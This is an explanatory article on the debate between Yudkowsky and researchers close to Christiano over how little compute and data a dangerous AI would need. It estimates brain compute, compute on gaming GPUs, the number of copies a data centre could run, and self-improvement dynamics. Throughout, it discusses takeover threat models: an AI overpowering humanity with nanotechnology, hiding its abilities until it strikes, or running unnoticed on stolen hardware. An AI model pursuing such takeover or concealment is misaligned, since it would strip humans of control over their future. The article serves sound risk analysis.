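# How Little Compute and Data a Dangerous AI Would Need: The Disagreement Between Yudkowsky and Researchers Close to Christiano

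## What the two sides agree on and where they part

Researchers who fear that artificial intelligence could take control of the future from humans have long disagreed about how many resources an AI would need to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the first people to write at length about the danger, thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI with the wrong goals could do decisive harm with little computing power, little data and hardly any physical equipment. Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI before he founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, accepts that humans could not control a vastly superhuman AI. But he doubts that the first dangerous systems will be vastly superhuman, or that they could become so with few resources.

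Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt are among the researchers who reason much as Christiano does, and both have argued the point at length. They work at Redwood Research, which studies how to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Like Christiano, they expect AI abilities to rise gradually, so that weaker, still manageable systems will exist for a while before overwhelming ones do, and they think people can use this interval to reduce the danger. The grouping is loose, and each of them speaks for himself. The periods they have in mind are short. Shlegeris's median estimate is about 18 months between AI that matches people across a broad range of skilled work and AI so superior that preventing a takeover becomes far harder, though he offers this as an impression, not a calculation. Greenblatt finds it plausible that people will have at least half a year to a year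 with AIs that are very helpful for safety research.

### The terms of the dispute

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer performs. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. An AI's training compute is the total FLOP used to produce it, and its running compute is the FLOP per second the finished system needs to operate. Suppose that training takes 10²⁶ FLOP and the finished AI runs on 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The training compute would be enough to run one copy for 10¹² seconds, or about 32,000 years. If training took 100 days, the same machines could in theory then run more than 100,000 copies at once. So an AI can take a great deal of compute to train but little to run, and anyone who can afford to train one can usually afford to run many copies.

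Algorithmic progress is the fall over time, due to better methods, in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from a given amount of data, so a more sample-efficient system needs less data to reach the same ability. Data here means anything the system learns from, such as text, images, records of games or the results of experiments.

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A takeover happens when such an AI, or a group of them, permanently takes control of the future from humans. How easily it could do so depends on how capable it is, and here the word "superintelligence" covers too much. A weak superintelligence is more capable than any individual human but not more capable than humanity as a whole. An overwhelming superintelligence is so far beyond humanity as a whole that people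 could not expect to resist it. (Raymond Arnold, who has argued with Shlegeris about this vocabulary, calls the weak kind "moderate"; Shlegeris calls something close to the overwhelming kind "galaxy-brained".)

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to overwhelming superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years. The usual explanation for a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement makes the next easier or quicker.

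The length of a takeoff also depends on the starting point one chooses, as the board game Go shows. In 1997, according to the *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for general readers, the best Go program beat an 11-year-old child who had given it a large head start. In March 2016 a program beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Programs thus took about eighteen years to go from below a child's level to above everyone's. But in September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, so the final rise from below professional level took six months. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of the institute's position, relies on those six months when it argues that AI spends little or no time at the level of top professionals. Greenblatt objects that the rise looks this short only if one defines the task as beating a top professional. Measured from the first programs that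 could play at all, it took years, and he sees the same pattern in chess, essay writing and computer code. Both are right about Go, but the example doesn't settle how long an AI would spend at the level of a good all-round scientist, which is the interval at stake.

### The shared ground

In June 2022 Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a numbered list written partly in response to Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin*. The agreements are substantial. The tenth is that AI systems "will ultimately be wildly superhuman", probably without strong technical hurdles around the human level. Christiano adds that AI could go from doing a tiny minority of the world's intellectual work to doing a large majority over a few years. The eleventh agreement is that if "incredibly powerful" unaligned AI systems were running on a server farm somewhere, humanity would have very little chance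 of keeping meaningful control over its future.

Christiano also thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for resistance. He thinks the wider intellectual world greatly overestimates how long AI will take to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable. He considers years more likely than decades, and months a real possibility.

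The eleventh agreement covers less than it may seem to. It assumes an AI that is already powerful and already has a server farm, and the two sides agree about what would follow from that. It leaves open how such an AI would come to exist and whether something much smaller than a server farm would be enough. The two sides therefore disagree about the first systems that could do serious harm and about how AI would develop from there.

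### Where they part

Yudkowsky often describes a single AI that designs nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) and uses it to overpower humanity after one failure of control. In his second disagreement, Christiano says this would happen if somebody were magically handed an extraordinarily powerful AI, but that nobody will be. He expects that by the time any AI can overpower humanity this way, other AIs will already have killed people by more ordinary methods or transformed human research and development.

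He argues that the earlier systems should be visible because of how developers train AI. They use stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network in whichever direction improves its score. If the score rewards impressive work, this process selects against any AI that hides its abilities and waits. So before an AI can develop nanotechnology, an earlier one should have openly done something slightly less impressive. But the argument may fail if developers train an AI on one kind of task and then use it on another, where nothing has selected against holding back.

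The other main disagreement is about self-improvement. Yudkowsky, as Christiano reads him, expects an AI to improve itself extremely fast before it can make superhuman contributions to other fields. Christiano expects AI to improve AI by doing research the way people do, a little at first and then more, with no special threshold at which it becomes "smart enough to improve itself". An AI that could double the pace of AI research could also greatly speed up research on alignment, the problem of giving an AI the intended goals. Because both would accelerate together, he rejects the argument that self-improvement quickly leads to lethally dangerous AI. That premise is open to doubt, because it may be much easier to tell whether an AI has become more capable than whether it has become better aligned, in which case AI labour would help capability research more than alignment research.

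Christiano warns that he mostly states his disagreements without argument, so his list is better evidence of what he believes than of what is true. MIRI does argue for its side. It points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. It adds that human brains had to fit through the birth canal, whereas an AI can sometimes be given ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. It also argues that an AI, being largely digital, can change itself far more quickly and deeply than a person can, which could lead to a feedback loop. These are good reasons to expect that AI will not stall for long at the human level, and Christiano does not dispute that. They are weaker support for the claim that a dangerous AI would need little compute and data. Connecting more chips increases intelligence by adding hardware, and only the self-modification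 argument suggests that an AI could become more intelligent without more hardware.

The points about takeoff in Christiano's list don't specify an amount of chips or data, but the amount needed affects whether weaker systems come first. If reaching overwhelming superintelligence takes large data centres, many researchers and several generations of models, then the intermediate generations have to come first, and people can use them, study them and be frightened by them. If one clever program on modest hardware can reach it alone, those generations may never exist, and the program might go unnoticed beforehand.

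### The dispute since 2008

The argument predates the AI systems it now concerns. In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else, a question that is also part of the later disagreement. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool whose costs would fall so low that it could enter and dominate most industries, and asked what could convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something comparable to the invention of animal brains. That same year, he made his case about learning from little data in the story "That Alien Message."

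Yudkowsky put the idea of self-improvement more formally in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a paper he announced in 2013. It starts from the statistician I. J. Good's thesis that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could do the same in turn, until the result vastly exceeded human intelligence. Yudkowsky hoped that economists would take up the open problems, because whether this process accelerates or stalls depends on how much each gain in intelligence contributes to the next. A few years later he told Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he did not see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long on a planet where computers are already everywhere. The remark is consistent with a belief that ordinary computers would be enough, but it does not prove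 that he held that belief.

Christiano set out the case for gradual progress in a February 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. Yudkowsky commented live on the essay in September 2021, the two then argued directly, and MIRI published the transcripts. The same series includes *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), in which Yudkowsky argues against using comparisons with biology to forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with the breadth of human ability). *AGI Ruin* and Christiano's list followed in 2022.

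By 2025 the field centred on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which companies built with enormous amounts of compute. Their success did not settle the argument, because another method might need less. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, argued in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that such a method exists. He expects a different kind of AI to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence after perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built on language models. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses economics to examine how much faster AI software would improve if the number of AI researchers kept growing while their compute stayed fixed. In the same year Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI restated the case for general readers in the book *If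 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, while Shlegeris and Greenblatt pressed MIRI on whether its argument assumes a fast takeoff without saying so.

### Four questions about resources

The claim that a dangerous AI would need "few resources" combines at least four claims. The first is about how much compute a human-level AI needs to run. If a single ordinary machine is enough, a stolen copy could run almost anywhere. The second is about what it takes to build a smarter AI, which may require training runs and experiments that use far more resources than running the AI that designs them. The third is about how much data an AI needs. An AI that learns a great deal from a few observations can skip many experiments, and physical experiments take time however fast the computer is. The fourth is about what an AI could achieve if it began with little more than an internet connection and had to acquire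 factories and laboratories from there.

A system that needs little human data may need a lot of compute. In MIRI's example, AlphaGo Zero became far stronger than any human Go player in three days without seeing any human games. It needed no human data because it could play against itself, which takes compute. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate as much experience as it needs, which a program for curing diseases or winning a war cannot do.

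Byrnes takes a more extreme position on some of these questions than on others. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* he treats 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about the speed of one gaming graphics card, as a very conservative upper bound on running compute. His figure of 0 to 30 person-years for building a superintelligence is also close to the extreme end. He is much less committal about physical means. In the same essay he asks whether a power-seeking AI could be "self-sufficient", or would need a working civilisation of millions or billions of people to keep the electricity on, mine metals and manufacture replacement chips and robot parts. He leaves open how little it would take to rebuild a chip industry from salvaged materials, but points out that the answer depends partly on how many chips, and of what kind, it takes to run an AGI.

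## How much compute a human-level mind needs to run

### The 286 and the home computer of 1995

Yudkowsky made his most extreme claim about the compute needed to run a human-level mind in a 2021 chat with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. Ngo asked how much improvement people could get out of existing hardware by working only on algorithms. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could "probably do human-equivalent human-speed general intelligence on a 286", a chip Intel introduced in 1982, though perhaps with worse fine motor control. He added that he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity levelled off at running an AGI on a home computer from 1995. He did not know whether getting fairly close to that would take people more like a hundred years or a thousand. Byrnes, who quotes the exchange in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, knows of no written argument for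 either claim.

Both claims are about what is eventually possible, either with a superintelligence writing the program or with human researchers improving it for centuries. Neither implies that the first human-level AI will be small, and Christiano's doubts are about the first dangerous systems. If the 286 claim were true, a superintelligent AI could leave human-level programs on almost any computer in the world, and shutting down the data centres would not remove them. But the AI would first have to become superintelligent on whatever hardware its developers had given it.

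One objection is that a 286 is too slow to react to live video, because it can't do even a few operations on every pixel of every frame. A small black-and-white video of 320 by 240 pixels at 30 frames per second has 2.3 million pixels per second. A 286 running at 12.5 million cycles per second has about five cycles for each pixel, and adding a single number from memory takes it about seven. However, a program doesn't have to look at every pixel. It can check one in sixteen until it finds the object it is looking for, and then follow only that part of the picture. Human vision, too, is sharp only in a small central patch. A good deal of scientific thinking also needs no video, so the objection makes the claim harder to believe but doesn't refute it.

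Memory is a harder problem. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes, roughly the text of sixteen long novels. Even a superintelligence could not fit more information than that into the chip's memory. Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for a program to match a human with so little stored knowledge. A program can sometimes work out a fact instead of storing it, but he thinks the chip is too slow to compensate for the missing memory this way. Home computers in 1995 usually had no more than 16 megabytes of working memory, but they were much faster and had hard disks.

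Byrnes asks whether a human-level AI could run on a gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card (GPU) that went on sale in 2022. By early 2023 Nvidia had sold about 130,000 of them, apparently mostly to private individuals. If one card is enough, the hardware is already in so many homes that governments could hardly keep track of it. Byrnes therefore doesn't think it matters much in practice whether an old, far weaker computer would also be enough.

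### Estimating from the brain

Byrnes estimates what it would take to run an AI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, about three years after the method for building one becomes widely known. That is after the first such system is built but long before anyone reaches the limit of what is possible. He gives a 75% chance that one PC with an RTX 4090 could run such an AI at human speed, and an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

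His starting point is the human brain. Since brains do think at a human level, the amount of calculation they perform must be enough, provided that programmers can find an algorithm about as good. The usual reference for this amount is Joe Carlsmith's report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. One of Carlsmith's methods is to count the signals. Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, called spikes, through junctions called synapses. The calculation has three steps:

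- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
- Each passes on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second.
- Reproducing the effect of one such spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP, so the whole brain comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

The range covers a factor of ten thousand, and Byrnes argues for the lower part of it. He traces the estimate of 10¹⁵ synapses to an unexplained number in a talk and to several numbers that Carlsmith all rounded up, and he thinks 10¹⁴ is a much better guess. He also prefers a rate of 0.1 spikes per second to 1. These figures give 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second. He counts 1 FLOP per spike, partly because of a paper that describes the relevant parts of a neuron as doing little more than combining signals with simple logical rules.

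He then argues that even this is too much, because it is the compute needed to imitate neurons, and an AI only has to produce the same results. His example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to make a perfectly faithful imitation of the console run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster than the original. Yet in the 1990s, less faithful imitations ran the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs. Byrnes guesses that understanding the brain's methods and programming them directly would take about 100 times less compute than simulating its cells, though he admits he offers no justification for the number.

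The estimate doesn't depend on that guess, because 10¹⁴ spikes per second at 1 FLOP each already come to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The factor of 100 is extra room for error. An RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, which is close enough for a calculation this rough. The number of FLOP per spike matters more. If each spike takes 100 FLOP to reproduce and the shortcut doesn't exist, the requirement rises to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, or about 120 cards.

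On the forecasting site Metaculus, 108 forecasters gave a much higher median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for an AI on a par with humans, five years after somebody first demonstrates one. This is 3,000 times Byrnes's figure and above the top of Carlsmith's range, even though the Metaculus test is easier to pass than Byrnes's von Neumann standard. Byrnes speculates that the forecasters imagined something like an enlarged language model passing the test by brute force. If so, the two estimates may not conflict much, since an inefficient early method could need 3 × 10¹⁷ even if a better one would need 10¹⁴.

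Yudkowsky doesn't trust comparisons with the brain in either direction. In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), he argues that anyone who understands how bodies and computers use energy can see that the processes are so different that the energy use of one tells you almost nothing about that of the other. He expects that people who knew how the first AGI worked would think the same about its compute and the brain's. This is a fair criticism of using the brain to predict what the first systems will need. It is less damaging to Byrnes's argument, which treats the brain as an upper bound on the compute needed once researchers have had a few years to improve their methods. Even so, the bound holds only if they find a method about as efficient as the brain's. Byrnes lists several ways he could be badly wrong, and the first is that researchers might miss an important principle and make up for it with hardware.

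### Memory, and what graphics cards are good at

A mind also needs memory to store what it knows. Byrnes estimates how much by comparing people with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He guesses that GPT-3 could be compressed to about 100 gigabytes, and that it holds about 100 times as much vocabulary, general knowledge and gossip as a person does. A person would then hold about one gigabyte of such knowledge, or 10¹⁰ bits. This knowledge takes up perhaps a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so the whole cortex would hold about 10¹¹ bits, or 10 gigabytes. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount.

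With 10¹⁴ synapses, this works out to a thousandth of a bit per synapse, which seems strangely wasteful. Byrnes argues that this is because synapses calculate as well as store information. For example, the visual part of the brain has to learn to detect edges separately for each small patch of the visual field, whereas a program can store one edge detector and use it everywhere.

In June 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, Byrnes said he was more comfortable with a limit of 100 gigabytes, or about 10¹² bits. He says that this makes little difference to his conclusion, but it does reduce the margin. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and can read about 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could hold ten gigabytes of knowledge and go through all of it a hundred times a second. A hundred gigabytes would not fit.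 The true amount may be well below the limit, and Byrnes points out that people seem to use only a small part of their memories in any one thought. Still, the claim that a single card is enough looks less secure on memory than on calculation.

Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience and deep learning, raised a related objection in the comments. He accepts the figure of about 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second, but says a graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, dense tables of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, so most entries in such a table would be zeros, and he calculates that running the brain's circuits in this form would take more like 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The card would also have to fetch about one byte from memory for each spike through a synapse, or 10¹⁴ bytes per second. An RTX 4090 can fetch 10¹² bytes per second, so the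 job would take a hundred cards. He thinks storing the knowledge more compactly would not help, because using it would then take more calculation.

Byrnes answers that if the brain's large storage reduced the calculation it needs, the brain should get more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does. He estimates that GPT-3 uses about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process one step of text and learn from it. If the language areas make up a tenth of a brain running at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, they use ten times as much per thought. Cannell uses a lower figure for the brain and finds the two about equal. He adds that the brain learned language from perhaps a hundredth as much text as GPT-3. This comparison can't settle much, because nobody knows whether one step of GPT-3 achieves as much as one human thought.

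The gap between them is smaller in practice than it sounds. A hundred gaming cards at about $2,500 each would cost $250,000, which a small company can afford. That many cards would be harder to hide than one PC, but the leading AI companies own far more.

### Whether brains are already close to the limit

Cannell also has a broader argument against Yudkowsky, about the brain's energy efficiency. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, the least energy that physics allows for a calculation at a given temperature. Neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of their fibres before they can fire again, and he took this as one sign that an AGI could be far more efficient than a brain. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, replies that this comparison understates the minimum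 energy the brain's work requires. A synapse performs something like a multiplication and an addition, which takes far more energy at minimum than flipping a switch, and the signal then has to travel to other neurons. Cannell thinks that, with this included, brains are about as efficient as any conventional computer could be. He notes that chipmakers are approaching the limits of miniaturisation while the brain still has the advantage, and expects that closing the gap will require chips that imitate the brain more directly.

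If brains are already close to the limit in both hardware and software, an AI has little room to become much more intelligent by redesigning itself. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell argues against the idea that an AI could do this within days or hours.

Several readers replied, much as MIRI does, that an AI can make up for inefficiency with more hardware. A superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory and give it a power station. Byrnes similarly argues that electricity for a chip using a thousand times the brain's 20 watts would cost about $2 an hour, less than the minimum wage where he lives. One critic says Cannell himself granted that energy would not tightly constrain early AGI.

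The energy needed for each operation doesn't determine how many operations intelligence requires, because a perfectly efficient chip can run a very wasteful program. Cannell makes a separate argument about software, that intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning method given enough compute, as the success of OpenAI's GPT models suggests. That success is good evidence that adding compute works, but much weaker evidence that no other method could get the same result with less. Cannell's arguments seriously weaken Yudkowsky's reasoning about thermodynamics and make a sudden leap through better hardware less likely. But they don't show that a human-level mind must use a lot of compute to run, and his own estimate of a hundred gaming cards suggests that it doesn't have to.

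### Christiano's crow

Christiano also allows that intelligence may take little compute to run. In a 2018 interview he said that AIs at about the level of crows, which would need very little compute, could do a significant part of human intellectual work. A computation much smaller than an insect's brain can beat any human at chess, a game that once seemed to demand all of a clever person's intelligence. Byrnes checked this comparison and found it plausible, because an AlphaZero-style program plays superhuman chess with fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thinks science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but he isn't sure how much better. He finds it quite conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, "would actually outcompete humans pretty badly at those tasks".

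Yudkowsky is in one respect more sceptical than Ngo. When Ngo suggested that training might produce a specialised AI that was good at science without much general intelligence, Yudkowsky said he had trouble imagining a mind with a chimpanzee's general intelligence that was superhuman at research. He made an exception for minds built by superintelligent designers, or by people who had what he calls the "Textbook From The Future". He says in Ngo and Yudkowsky that someone with enough knowledge could build almost any kind of mind on purpose.

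Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore agree more than their reputations suggest about how much compute a human-level mind will ultimately need to run. They disagree about what developers will find through ordinary training before anyone has the textbook. Christiano's case for gradual progress can hold even if a gaming PC is eventually more than enough to run such a mind.

### How many minds a data centre could run

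The number of copies that could run at the same time depends heavily on which estimate is right. If one data-centre GPU performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, eight of them, about as many as fit in one server, perform 8 × 10¹⁵, and a cluster of 100,000 performs 10²⁰. Dividing each total by the compute needed to run one mind at human speed gives the number of copies that hardware could run.

| Running compute per mind (FLOP per second) | On 8 GPUs | On 100,000 GPUs |
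|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Byrnes's upper bound) | 80 | 1,000,000 |
| 10¹⁵ (the middle of Carlsmith's range, in powers of ten) | 8 | 100,000 |
| 3 × 10¹⁷ (the Metaculus median) | One, at under 3% of human speed | About 330 |

A thief who stole the program would need 300 GPUs to run a single copy at full speed if the Metaculus figure is right, but one stolen server would run enough copies to staff a research department if Byrnes's figure is right. The company that owned the cluster would have a few hundred extra researchers under the Metaculus figure and a million under Byrnes's.

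These numbers assume that the chips spend all their time on useful calculation, and they would be lower if Cannell is right about memory. If each mind needs a hundred GPUs because fetching data takes so much time, the cluster runs 1,000 minds. Identical copies could share much of the fetching, because many of them can use the same data once it is fetched. But they would lose that advantage if each copy kept learning and came to store different things, and Byrnes considers continued learning essential for real AGI.

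According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the AI chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the combined computing power of about 2 million H100s, the Nvidia GPU that roughly matches the one in the example. Those chips could run about 20 million human-level minds if each needed 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or fewer than 7,000 if each needed 3 × 10¹⁷.

### What already runs on a gaming card

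No AI yet meets Byrnes's standard on any hardware, so nobody can directly measure how much compute one would need to run. But researchers can measure how long it takes for models that run on a gaming PC to match the abilities of the best existing models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, did this in 2025. It calculated the size of the largest language model that would fit on Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, assuming that users compress the model to about four bits per parameter (parameters are the numbers a model adjusts in training). The limit was 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for its successor, the RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. Epoch then compared the best freely available models of that size with the best models of any kind.

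The small models were on average 6 to 12 months behind. The gap was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. In July 2025, for example, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG AI Research scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, one point below OpenAI's o1 score from December 2024. GPT-4, which Epoch AI lists at 1.8 trillion parameters, scored 31% on the same test in June 2023. About two years later, a Tencent model less than 1/400 the size, with 4.2 billion parameters, scored 61%.

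These comparisons probably overstate how capable the small models are. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the gap in everyday use may be somewhat longer. Many small models also reason at length before they answer, so a model with 400 times fewer parameters doesn't use 400 times less compute per question. Long reasoning also takes up memory. Epoch AI assumed 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in memory at a time, but reasoning models could already average 20,000 in a single answer.

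The data for gaming cards end in August 2025. Epoch AI published a more recent comparison in October 2026, which covers models of any size that anyone may download. In cyber capabilities, the best of these was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. Most people could not run the largest downloadable models at home, but a thief or a small company might be able to run them on a few servers.

If human-level AI followed the same pattern, it would run on gaming PCs within about a year of first running in a data centre, well under the three years Byrnes allows. That is also no longer than the half-year to a year in which Greenblatt hopes very helpful AIs can assist with safety research, so more than a few companies might be able to run such systems before that research had achieved much.

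The order in which the abilities appeared also favours Christiano. Large models that few organisations could afford to build had them first, and small models caught up later, in some cases because developers trained them on a larger model's output. Byrnes doubts that this order will hold for AGI. He argues that researchers do far more experiments on small clusters than on the largest ones, so a startup or a university group could come across a much better algorithm and take it to human level on the machines it already had. But he expects this from a new kind of AI, so the record of language models can't confirm it or rule it out.

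## How much compute it takes to build something far smarter

A computer that can run a mind may be far too small for the training and experiments needed to produce one. So even if Byrnes is right that a gaming PC could run a human-level AI, that AI might not be able to build a much smarter successor on the same PC. If a weak superintelligence needs only a few chips to become an overwhelming one, it can stay hidden, but if it needs a data centre, it has to get hold of one first, which takes time and may attract attention.

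### Returns on reinvested thinking

In recursive self-improvement, an AI uses its thinking to get more computing power, faster chips or better algorithms, each of which improves its thinking. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls the gain from each round the return on cognitive reinvestment and explains it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Splitting uranium atoms release neutrons, which can split more atoms. The number k is how many new neutrons each neutron leads to on average, so the reaction dies out if k is below one and grows if k is above one. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

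Yudkowsky doesn't claim that intelligence behaves like uranium. He uses k to describe three possible outcomes:

- **Fizzle (k below one).** Each further gain takes exponentially more work. Suppose an AI puts in an amount of work w and gains log(w). If w is 1,000, the gain is about 6.908. Adding this gain to the work and trying again gives about 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- **Combustion (k slightly above one).** AIs gradually do more of the world's research, and growth speeds up. No single AI matters much compared with the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
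- **Explosion (k well above one).** The first AI that gets good returns on its own improvement becomes vastly smarter before anyone has time to build a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky argues for an intelligence explosion partly from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence apparently did not become exponentially harder to find. He adds that civilisation has grown exponentially even though people could never use their discoveries to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons. An AI could use its discoveries to improve its own mind, so he expects it to grow much faster.

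This argument is more about how fast an AI could improve than about how little compute it would need. In Yudkowsky's own intelligence explosion scenario, an AI that starts small may rewrite its software, but it may also buy or steal access to "orders of magnitude more hardware".

Christiano's view that self-improvement is ordinary research, the fourth disagreement on his list, is compatible with k eventually passing one. If AIs take over the work piece by piece, k rises gradually, and growth speeds up over several generations of AI. Christiano rejects the idea that one system pushes k past one on its own while AI still contributes little to research elsewhere.

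Cannell doubts that software can improve very far on fixed hardware. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he points out that programmers long ago got everything they could out of the Atari games console, and that no engineer, however clever, will run a modern graphics engine on it. There must be a similar limit for AI on any given chip, but the Atari example doesn't show where it is.

The human brain gives a better idea of the compute needed. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell estimates that a brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP in its first 30 years. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, mostly in 2022, so large training runs already exceed the top of his range. An RTX 4090, the gaming card from the previous section, performs at most about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. One card would need almost 40 years to reach the bottom of his range, and a hundred cards would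 need about five months. Taken at face value, this estimate suggests that a small company could train a human-level mind if it knew the right method, but someone with a single card could not.

### Byrnes's case for one graphics card

Byrnes expects a new kind of AI that learns more like the brain, and in *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that something like one gaming GPU could train it from scratch to human level. He also puts the training compute at a thousandth of what companies used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's total is 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would take an RTX 4090 almost eight years at the speed given above. Ten H100s, the data-centre chips he expects researchers to use, could do it in about three weeks. So his claim is better read as being about a small, cheap set of chips than about a single card. Even so, he thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could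 afford to train a superintelligence once the method was known.

Byrnes bases the estimate on his views about what the brain computes, which he doesn't defend in the essay. He argues more fully for his claim that getting from an unimpressive version of the new AI to a superintelligent one would take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human text. An AI that had to work things out for itself would be worse than language models at everything for a long time, and few people would pay attention to it. Byrnes thinks that by the time it could do valuable work that language models couldn't, its developers would already have solved nearly all the problems involved in making it superintelligent. They could then make it larger and faster, run many copies, and let the copies share what they learned.

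He thinks this last stretch would take at most two years, and that a single training run might cover all of it. Unlike Yudkowsky, he doesn't rely on AI improving AI. In his view, an AI good enough at research to redesign itself would already be good at everything else, so the most dangerous part of the change would be over.

One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes replies that people sometimes overlook simple ideas for a long time, such as wheels on suitcases, and that a famous problem can go unsolved for decades and then turn out to have a short solution. The brain shows that a better learning method exists, but we can't tell from this how many steps people will need to find it.

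### Greenblatt's reply

In the comments on the essay, Greenblatt argues that people will build weaker versions of any new kind of AI first. He thinks somebody will find an inefficient method before anyone finds an efficient one, and will make up for the inefficiency with a large cluster. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody will have used a much bigger cluster to train a system that can automate large parts of AI research.

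Byrnes had asked what could hold progress back once the new AI was doing impressive things. Greenblatt answers that inefficiency could, because an early version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. Reducing this to the brain's level would take a while. He adds that a 30-page guide could describe the core of modern language models, yet researchers needed many years to develop them to their current state.

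Greenblatt also uses Go to estimate how much compute it takes to cross the human range. He measures skill in standard deviations, where a player two standard deviations above the middle is better than about 98% of players. By his estimate, ten times as much compute raised AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, by two to four standard deviations. Going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one, a gap of about 5.5 standard deviations, would then take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For future AIs that are about as good as top humans, he expects only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held over the whole gap, closing it with hardware alone would take about 40,000 times as much compute. An AI with a few chips would have to make up for nearly all of that compute with better algorithms.

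Byrnes thinks that once people understood the brain's method in outline, they could quickly look up the details in some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely, at least before AIs can automate AI research.

Another commenter supported Greenblatt by arguing that evolution proceeds in small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's method may consist of something like 20 separate innovations. Researchers who had found only some of them might have an AI that was very expensive, or about as capable as an unskilled worker. Byrnes replied that such an AI would not impress anyone, because it would do nothing that existing systems couldn't.

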